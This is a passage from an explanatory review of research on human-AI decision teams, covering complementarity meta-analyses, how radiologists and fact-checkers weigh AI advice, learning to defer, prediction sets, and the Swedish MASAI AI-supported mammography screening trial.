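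An average gain like this can arise even if no player beats both their own solo score and the model's. Suppose one player would score 40 alone, another would score 60, and the model scores 50. If the weaker player copies the model and scores 50, while the stronger one ignores it and scores 60, their average rises from 50 to 55, which is also above the model's score. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players, depending on the product, did beat both scores. The average gain over the better of the two scores was clearly positive for only one of the three products, and slightly negative for one on which the model did well.

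Riedl and Weidmann found complementarity even though the AI alone clearly did better than people alone. In their main data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself. In a conversation, people can ask for a missing step or challenge a mistaken one, which they can't do with a bare recommendation. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would be much harder to beat.

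### Whether newer AI changes the result

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used models much weaker than today's, and the results seemed to be improving. Compared with their better member, teams scored −0.56 in papers from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect.

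AutoAnalysis, a 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier meta-analysis. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and these may not be typical of the rest.

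AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, which could have introduced errors. An agent built on another company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. A more serious limitation is that Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were already out of date. Newer models would probably increase augmentation, which was larger when the AI was the stronger member of the team. They are less likely to produce complementarity, which gets harder to achieve as the AI improves.

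### Objections to the yardstick

Requiring a human-AI team to outperform its better member is a demanding test, and an organisation may not know in advance which member is better. But a hospital can run a trial to measure how well its program performs alone. Even if the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital should know how much accuracy is lost as a result.

Another objection is that many participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and that every experiment took place in a laboratory or online. In the 2024 data, the average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, so experts did not appear to use the advice better, although their interval was wide (−0.51 to 0.04). *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, also found that teams rarely achieved complementarity. Another review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*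 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

Average accuracy may also miss the main reason for keeping a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people could be worth including if they prevent rare but disastrous errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. The experiments were poorly suited to detecting this benefit because, with 30 cases each, only about 3 participants in 100 would see an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

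Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, rather than as the goal. In their view, a patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis from a reliable team, meaning one that usually gives adequate answers in cases of that kind. Other support for reliability comes from tests on new patients, proper training, continued monitoring and clear responsibility for mistakes. A team can be reliable without complementarity, since a doctor who always deferred to a flawless AI would be reliable even though no team could outperform that AI. Complementarity also isn't sufficient for reliability, because two poor members can achieve it, and a team can become more accurate while losing patients' trust.

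This is a good argument against using complementarity as the only standard, but the comparison with AI alone is still necessary. A hospital could train its doctors, monitor their results and hold them responsible, and the doctors using an AI program could still miss more cancers than the program would alone. The hospital might reasonably accept some extra missed cancers in return for having a doctor who answers for the decision, but it can't judge that trade-off without measuring how many more are missed.

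## How people use AI advice

In five of the seven clinical studies, the doctors rejected most of the AI's correct advice on cases they had got wrong. Researchers usually use Bayesian updating as the standard for how much weight the doctors should have given that advice. In Bayesian updating, a rational person starts with the odds of a condition, based on how common it is, and multiplies them by the strength of each new piece of evidence.

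Suppose 20 per cent of patients with a certain cough have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A doctor reads a patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 50 per cent (1 to 1). A program that uses only blood tests puts it at 33 per cent (1 to 2). The lower figure looks like a reason to worry less. But the program would have given 20 per cent without the blood tests, so they have doubled the odds of pneumonia. If the X-ray and the blood tests are independent evidence, the doctor should double their own odds too, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and conclude that the chance is 67 per cent. (Independent here means that among patients with pneumonia, and among those without it, the X-ray doesn't help to predict the blood tests.)

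### Too much weight or too little

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from this standard with two weights, d for the person's own view and b for the AI's evidence:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(factor by which the AI's evidence changes the odds)

For a Bayesian, both weights are 1. Automation bias means b is greater than d, and automation neglect means b is less than d. In the pneumonia example, a doctor with a b of 2 quadruples the odds instead of doubling them and reaches 80 per cent, while a doctor with a b of 0.5 reaches only 59 per cent.

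Automation bias is more dangerous than automation neglect. If doctors treat patients whose chance of pneumonia exceeds 70 per cent, the one with automation bias treats a patient whose chance, given the evidence, is lower than that. Automation neglect can't cause an error like that by itself. Doctors who underrate the AI but give their own view its proper weight move their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision the advice changes is one that a Bayesian would have changed too. They gain less from the AI than they could, but they are no worse off than they would be without it.

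Early research on computer advice concentrated on automation bias. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers after flawed advice from software. As programs improved, researchers more often found people overruling advice that was better than their own judgement. These findings are compatible, because people who give an AI half the weight it deserves will still follow some of its errors. The same people will therefore seem to rely on the AI too much if a researcher looks only at the cases it got wrong, and too little if the researcher looks only at the cases it got right.

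Automation neglect describes how much weight people give to advice, whatever their reason. One possible reason is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm and prefer their own or another person's judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In-Mind suggests another reason, that the person legally and ethically responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving the AI's answer doesn't feel like a contribution.

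### Counting the same shadow twice

Now suppose the program reads the same X-ray as the doctor. The doctor sees a shadow that quadruples the odds of pneumonia, from 1:4 to 1:1, and puts the chance at 50 per cent. The program's estimate reflects the same shadow, but also its sharp edges, which the doctor overlooked and which halve the odds. Its estimate is therefore 33 per cent, as before. This time the doctor should adopt it, because it takes account of everything the doctor saw and the edges as well. A doctor who treats the program as independent evidence will go up to 67 per cent.

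In both versions of the example, the doctor estimates 50 per cent and sees 33 per cent on the screen. The right conclusion is 67 per cent if the program used blood tests and 33 per cent if it used the X-ray, but the doctor can't tell from the numbers alone which it used.

Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect. Unlike automation neglect, it can move an estimate in the wrong direction, so advice can harm even people who don't overrate the AI. Amin and colleagues' model assumed that people double count in this way, and the radiology experiment tested whether professionals do.

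### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert, an AI program trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each possible finding but had no access to the history.

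To measure how advice changes a person's mind, researchers need to know what that person would have thought without it. For 159 of the radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues used different patients in each condition. But the 33 in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

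Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the five radiologists' average probability was above 50 per cent. Against this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants on the two main findings, cloudy areas in the lung and abnormalities of the heart or the space around it.

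A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and the standard, so an answer of 30 per cent when a finding was absent counted as an error of 0.30. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009 (standard error 0.004), or 4 per cent. AI predictions increased it by 0.003 (standard error 0.004). That is indistinguishable from no effect, and an improvement of more than about 2 per cent is unlikely. The predictions did influence the radiologists, as the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent when they could see them.

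The average effect was nearly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its predicted probability was intermediate. They helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

Automation neglect, or giving the AI's evidence too little weight, would not have produced any losses on its own. The model that fitted best combined neglect with double counting, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own view. Double counting was particularly evident when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent. Radiologists raised their own estimates on average in these cases, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them. The two main radiological findings were present in about 15 per cent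 of cases, so even a prediction of 30 per cent looks like evidence of disease to a radiologist who forgets that their own estimate already reflects the same shadow.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how double counting would affect each one. "Right direction" and "wrong direction" are relative to how a Bayesian would have moved.

| Effect of double counting | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change for a Bayesian |
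|---|---|---|---|
| **Right direction, but not too far** | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| **Right direction, but too far** | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| **Wrong direction** | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The large gain on a quarter of the readings and the smaller losses on the rest almost exactly cancel out. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. This doesn't fit the rival explanation that radiologists let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them because they fear being sued for a missed disease.

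The results depend partly on the standard, which is expert opinion rather than a biopsy. When Agarwal and colleagues built a standard from the participants' own pooled readings, the AI beat only 43 to 48 per cent of the participants. The AI's average effect was still small or harmful under every standard they tried, ranging from an improvement of 0.006 to a deterioration of 0.019. The benefit of clinical history is less certain, because it disappeared when the standard came from participants who had not seen the history. That standard is a poor way to judge the history's value, but the original has the opposite problem, because the five experts had all seen the history and participants who had also seen it were more likely to agree with them.

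### Whether people distrust the AI or overrate themselves

People can give an AI's advice too little weight either because they underrate the AI or because they overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid members of the public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and for some statements they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, made without web access. Seeing this estimate raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent, but the AI alone scored 73.3 per cent. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by copying it.

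The problem was mainly overconfidence. Of the statements that participants had called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. By comparing judgements made with and without the AI's estimate, Agarwal and colleagues worked out how informative people's own research was and how strongly they reacted to it. People's beliefs swung too far in response to their own research but responded about correctly to the AI. (The calculation assumes that everyone combines the two in the same way.)

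The radiologists seemed to make the opposite mistake, giving their own view a weight near 1 and the AI's a much lower one. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies. Moehring says the groups differed because radiologists have spent years learning how far to trust their own readings, whereas the fact-checkers were amateurs.

This explanation is plausible, but the contrast may be weaker than it looks. In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues also ran their model after correcting each radiologist's stated probabilities to match how often that radiologist was right. Double counting still fitted best, but the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view. The radiologists also expressed little distrust of the AI. Only 16 per cent thought it inaccurate, and 13 per cent thought it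 unlikely to help in practice.

Self-knowledge also seems to matter among radiologists. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. Overall accuracy was 90.1 per cent without the AI and 90.6 with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would help them use the AI.

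Both explanations assume that people weigh evidence roughly as a Bayesian would, but with the wrong weights. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found signs that people do something simpler. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which stated only that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their answer. Those with a strong initial view barely changed their answers when the verdict agreed with them, and changed them most when it contradicted them.

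The formula with weights b and d predicts the reverse for people with strong views, since multiplying the odds changes a probability of 5 per cent much less than one of 50 per cent. A better fit came from a rule in which people keep any estimate that already agrees with the verdict, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest estimate that does. Under this rule, someone at 70 per cent would not change their estimate after a verdict of "over 21", although a Bayesian would become more confident. The radiologists saw probabilities rather than verdicts, so this rule may not describe them. But it suggests that people can fail to benefit from good advice even if they neither distrust the AI nor overrate themselves.

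### Whether a better AI makes people careless

People can make mistakes when they combine AI advice with what they know, and the advice can also change how much effort they put into finding out more. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either accept an AI's verdict on an applicant or study the application properly, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose the recruiter finds the effort about as unpleasant as a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the recruiter checks every application and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the recruiter accepts every verdict because checking isn't worth the effort. The recruiter is then better off than with the less accurate AI, but the employer is worse off because 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong.

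In a 2020 model by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, people may put in less effort when the AI they use is better, so an organisation may prefer a less accurate AI that keeps them attentive.

Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 applications for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the recruiters' judgments of mathematical ability could be checked against the test results. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and knew which kind they had. Those with a better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

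Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, says that recruiters with good AI also did worse than those with no AI. The study's abstract compares only better and weaker AI, which supports concern about careless use but not the conclusion that recruiters should work without AI.

Later experiments found much smaller effects on effort than Dell'Acqua's, where Agarwal and colleagues put the fall at nearly 40 per cent. In their own fact-checking study, seeing the AI's estimate reduced effort by 9 to 11 per cent, whether measured by time, clicks on a search link or reported use of outside sources. People spent about 40 per cent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as completely uncertain, though the first kind may also have been slightly easier. But the lost effort made people's own information only a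 little less accurate, and they did better overall when the AI's estimate was more precise. The radiologists spent 4 per cent longer on each patient when they had the AI.

The radiology result compares having an AI with not having one, and CheXpert was far from perfect, so it doesn't refute Dell'Acqua. The fact-checking study is a closer test because it varied how precise the AI's information was. It found no benefit from making the information less precise, possibly because the fact-checkers' own research was often wrong. Dell'Acqua's argument depends on how well people do when they try. If careful study made the recruiter only 92 per cent accurate, the 95 per cent accurate AI would be the better choice even for a recruiter who had stopped checking. Deliberately giving people a worse AI therefore makes sense only where attentive people are very accurate and nobody can find another way to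 keep them attentive.

### What might help

One common proposal is to show people how confident the AI is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, the extent to which confidence is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. An AI that reported 80 per cent confidence in every case and was right 80 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help people decide which advice to reject. Even informative probabilities are not enough, because the radiologists saw them and still made mistakes when the AI was unsure.

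In-Mind recommends replacing percentages with labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", which people may find easier to use. The fact-checkers did as well with only three possible signals (72.5 per cent correct) as with exact probabilities (72.3). This suggests that people lose little from coarser information, but each signal was itself a percentage, so the comparison did not test whether words work better than numbers. A designer could also exaggerate the AI's confidence to make up for people's overconfidence, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade once people learn the figures are inflated.

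Having people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which might keep them thinking for themselves, did not help in these studies. The 35 radiologists who first assessed every patient without the AI got no benefit from it on average afterwards, and the doctors in the seven clinical studies, who also answered first, were reluctant to change their answers. Whether doctors answer before or after seeing the advice may matter more when they work with language models. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how much the AI helped them.

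Explanations made little difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. An article in In-Mind argues that technical details of how an AI works are often unhelpful and sometimes confusing, and suggests telling people which kinds of case the AI handles well or badly. An explanation could also reduce double counting, though the radiology experiment did not test this. If the program highlighted the shadow on the X-ray, the doctor would at least know that its 33 per cent reflected something they had already taken into account.

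The evidence on training is discouraging so far, though the training in these experiments was brief. The radiologists first learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw 50 examples of its predictions and had to pass a comprehension test. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement and still gave their own research too much weight. In the face-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how accurate the AI was, and both groups revised their estimates in the same pattern.

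Training should depend on the mistake people make. Overconfident people need to see their own errors, while people who underrate the AI need to see its successes. Telling doctors to trust the AI more could backfire if they also double count the evidence they share with it. In the example of the shared shadow, a doctor using the radiologists' weights would go from 50 to 54 per cent when the right answer was 33. Giving the AI full weight would take the same doctor to 67. Until doctors learn to allow for shared evidence, a hospital may do better to withhold the AI's estimate in some cases, which is one argument for dividing cases between people and AI.

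Moehring told Krass that developers could instead train an AI to focus on information that people tend to miss. Its advice would then be closer to independent evidence, and doctors would be right to treat it that way. Such a program might be less accurate on its own than one trained to use everything in the image, so a hospital that compared programs only by how accurate they are on their own would probably reject it.

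## Dividing cases between people and AI

Selective automation needs a rule for which cases go to the AI and which go to a person. The simplest rule gives the AI the cases it is confident about, but Peng and colleagues proved that this is guaranteed to be safe only when the AI is completely certain.

A rule based on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how good the person is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a program that often fails to recognise melanomas without pigment, and so passes every suspected one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would do better with the program's uncertain predictions. They therefore want a rule that accounts for the strengths of both the program and the doctor, and call the task of finding one from data "learning to defer". For fairness, a less biased program should also keep more of the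 cases from any group of patients the doctor is biased against.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the basic objective, which is to minimise the team's errors:

share of wrong decisions = share the AI decides wrongly + share the person decides wrongly

The best rule sends a case to the person if

chance that the person is right on cases like this ≥ chance that the AI's preferred answer is right

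Suppose the program gives an 80 per cent probability that a scan is healthy, and radiologists are right about 90 per cent of similar scans. The scan should go to a radiologist. If the program's confidence on another scan is only 60 per cent, but radiologists are right about 55 per cent of similar ones, the hospital should use the program's answer. The hospital can also account for the radiologist's time. If it treats the time for a reading as equivalent to a 5 per cent chance of error, it should send a scan to the radiologist only when they are at least five percentage points more likely than the program to be right.

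Assigning each case to either a person or an AI can produce smaller errors than combining their judgments. In Donahue and colleagues' example with two types of patient, a team that took a weighted average of the doctor's and the algorithm's grades was off by 0.45 of a grade. Assigning each type of patient to whichever of the two graded that type more accurately would reduce the error to 0.275.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that people may have information the AI lacks, so they can be worth consulting even if the AI makes perfect use of its data. But the rule has to assign each case before anyone has found out what the person knows. Meehl's formula gave a high probability that the professor would go to the cinema, so under selective automation nobody would have asked the observer who knew about the professor's broken leg. A calibrated estimate of 95 per cent already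 allows for such surprises on average, but once the decision is automatic, nobody checks for them in individual cases.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best partner

If people will decide some of the cases, an AI's mistakes on those cases don't matter, so a developer may do better to train it for the rest. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of data that a simple model can't fit at once. For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease, which the doctor always diagnoses correctly, and 400 have a rare form, on which the doctor only guesses.

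| | Right on common form | Right on rare form | Program alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General program** | 80% | 80% | 800 | 920 |
| **Specialised program** | 50% | 95% | 680 | 980 |

In both teams, the doctor handles the common form and the program handles the rare one. A hospital that compared the programs without the doctor would choose the general one, and 60 more patients would get the wrong diagnosis than with the other program.

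Mozannar and Sontag look for such a division by adding "ask the expert" to the answers the program can give. In training, this answer counts as correct whenever the expert was right, so the program learns to classify and to defer at the same time. The benefit should be greatest when data are scarce or the model is simple, because a program good enough to learn both forms of the disease wouldn't have to specialise.

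Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, reach a similar conclusion for a person who can accept the AI's advice or work out the answer alone. In their main example, a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A person who works out the answer is always right but loses half a point for doing so, which leaves 0.5. Accepting advice that has a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) on average, which reaches 0.5 when p is 0.75. A rational person therefore ignores any advice below 75 per cent confidence, so the developer should concentrate on making the AI reliable above that level.

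The idea proved hard to put into practice. Bansal and colleagues retrained two kinds of model on four real datasets, covering lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected team payoff usually rose, but the payoff calculated from actual outcomes fell in all eight cases. For one model of hospital deaths, expected payoff rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while the payoff from actual outcomes fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The two measures can diverge partly because expected payoff rises when the AI becomes more confident in an answer that was already right, which does not raise the actual payoff. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the datasets found models with better actual payoffs, but the improvement on real data never exceeded 0.007. These tests also used simulated people who always behaved rationally.

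### Giving people a shortlist

The AI can also rule out unlikely answers and leave the person to choose among the rest. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed building this shortlist, called a prediction set, so that it contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into 16 categories, and its designer wants a shortlist that includes the right category about 90 per cent of the time. The designer checks what probability the classifier gave to the right category for each of a set of photographs with known labels. If that probability was at least 8 per cent for nine photographs in ten, the shortlist for a new photograph includes every category with at least 8 per cent. If the classifier rates a photograph as 50 per cent bear, 30 per cent dog and 12 per cent cat, the shortlist would contain those three options. A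 higher cut-off makes the choice easier but leaves out the right answer more often.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested shortlists on 2,751 people, using the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study. People alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the classifier 84.8 per cent. Some participants had to choose from the shortlist, while others could pick "Other" and give a different answer. Those who had to stay on the shortlist were more accurate across the whole range of useful cut-offs, even though they were always wrong when it left out the right answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) justifies the restriction on the grounds that people who may leave the shortlist do well only if they know when to do so.

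The result may not carry over to doctors, who often have contextual information that the classifier lacks. A doctor who has just learned that a patient returned from a malarial region needs to be able to add malaria to the list. An optional shortlist would allow this, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) offers experimental evidence that people can use prediction sets well. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not fully specify how best to use one. A list of three diagnoses does not show whether they are equally likely or one is much more likely than the others.

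For a yes-or-no decision, a compulsory shortlist amounts to selective automation. The AI decides the case if the shortlist contains only one answer, and the person decides if it contains both.

### How sorting changes the people

Most methods of learning to defer assume that people will be as accurate on the cases they receive as they were on the same cases before. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Much of the Same* by asking 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A deferral method had assigned all of these images to people. For some participants, half the galaxies were smooth, while for others either 90% or 10% were.

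People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 72 per cent of smooth galaxies correctly when half were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. This is the opposite of the usual worry about screening, which is that people overlook what they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, people were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a longer run.

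Deferral can produce lopsided sets because programs tend to make low-confidence predictions about whatever was rare in their training data. On chest X-rays, three deferral methods that passed on 10 per cent of all cases passed on 38 to 48 per cent of those in the rarer class, which made up 3 per cent of the training data. The radiologist's set could still be more even than it would be without the AI. If the class was just as rare among the test X-rays, it would make up 12 to 15 of every 100 cases passed on, compared with about 3 without the AI. The participants were also amateurs who got no feedback and did not know the mix in advance. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people what mix to expect, among other remedies.

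### Choosing which cases to automate

Agarwal and colleagues designed their fact-checking study to find the best division of cases while allowing for people's reactions to it. Their method uses V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability x that the statement is true. Someone who follows the AI answers "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below, and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The AI should therefore decide the cases where V(x) is less than max(x, 1 − x), and the person should decide those where it is greater.

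If the AI rates 1,000 statements as 95 per cent likely to be true, following it gets 950 right. People who see the AI's estimate might get only 880 right, an invented but plausible figure, because some of them trust their own faulty research over the AI. Letting the AI decide these cases alone would then prevent 70 errors.

If the AI rates each of 1,000 statements as 55 per cent likely to be true, following the AI would give 550 correct answers. In the experiment, V was 0.62 at x = 0.50 and 0.64 at x = 0.57, so people would get about 630 right. Leaving these statements to people would prevent about 80 errors.

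A perfectly rational person could always copy the AI, so their V(x) would never be below max(x, 1 − x). If accuracy is all that matters, automating a decision therefore makes sense only when people misuse the AI's advice. Training that corrected their overconfidence would leave fewer cases worth automating to improve accuracy, although automation would still save time.

The shape of V also determines how much to tell people about the cases they keep. Suppose the AI rates half of a group of statements at 40 per cent and half at 60. If people see only the average, their accuracy is V(0.5). If they see the exact estimates, it is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). Exact estimates are at least as good whenever V is convex (curves upwards), as it approximately was in the fact-checking data. If precise advice made people as careless as Dell'Acqua's recruiters, V might curve downwards instead, and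 showing coarser estimates could help.

Agarwal and colleagues predict how an untried arrangement will perform by assuming that people's accuracy depends only on x, the probability that a statement is true, however they learn it. For example, if people know only that 57 per cent of the statements they receive are true, their accuracy should be V(0.57), or 64 per cent.

### Testing the predictions

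In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's estimates. The AI alone would have been more accurate than these people when its estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and less accurate in between. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to predict how five policies would perform. In September they tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

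| AI decides alone if its estimate is | What people see on other statements | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33% or above 69%** | AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| **Below 40% or above 67%** | Share of these statements that are true (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| **Never** | AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| **Never** | One of three rounded estimates (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
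| **Never** | Share of all statements that are true (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI's estimates, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption about V does not account for.

Full automation would have scored 73.3 per cent, so both policies that divided the statements achieved complementarity. People also spent less time under the best policy, averaging about 20 seconds per statement (including those the AI handled), compared with 45 when they decided every statement with the AI's help.

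Showing people the AI's estimate added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about. The top two policies differed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's estimates on the remaining statements were all fairly close to 50 per cent, so people learned little from them. Combining people's views with the AI's would not have helped much either. Software that had both the person's stated probability and the AI's estimate for every statement reached 75.3 per cent, against 74.9 for the best policy.

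Other tasks may leave more room for collaboration. Unlike GPT-4o, the fact-checkers could search the web, and their judgements correlated only weakly with its estimates. The statements were politically neutral, and mistakes had no serious consequences. When a person and a program examine the same evidence, as in the radiology experiment, people's accuracy is less likely to depend on x alone. A hospital would therefore need to test each arrangement before relying on the predictions.

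### What a stronger model leaves for people

V describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could use it to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They gave Sol web access, ran it on 5,000 of the statements, and combined its estimates with the V they had measured in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides everything** | 73.3% | 86.4% |
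| **People decide everything, seeing the AI's estimate** | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| **Best division of cases** | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| **Share of cases that go to people** | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still receive about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Sol rarely gives uncertain estimates, and most of the statements it would pass to people have estimates near 33 or 69 per cent, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Putting people in charge of every decision would be 3.4 points worse than leaving everything to Sol. With GPT-4o, putting people in charge was predicted to be slightly better than full automation.

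No one in the study worked with Sol, so these figures depend on people responding to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, which they may not. If Sol is still uncertain about a statement after searching the web, a person with a search engine may be unable to settle it either, in which case people would contribute even less. Some of Sol's apparent errors came from problems in the answer key. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of them and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all the apparent errors, Sol would be wrong on about 5 per cent of statements instead of 14, though 20 is a small sample.

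The estimate doesn't mean that people will soon be unnecessary in every high-stakes decision. A model with web access can find the public information that fact-checking depends on, but a social worker who has visited a family knows things that no model can look up. A better model would not reduce the value of that knowledge in the same way.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence from real practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores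 of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also used the AI system to help spot cancers.

This is a cautious way to divide cases, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and the AI determined only how much human attention each one received.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates and the reduction in reading come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

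| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44 per cent less reading. For every 1,000 women, that means about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000.

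Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. The trial used interval cancers as its main measure because screening had failed to catch them. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, about 82 women screened with AI had interval cancers, compared with 93 screened without it.

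The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers, as it aimed to. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that range includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but it does show that the service could cut reading by almost half without a large increase in them.

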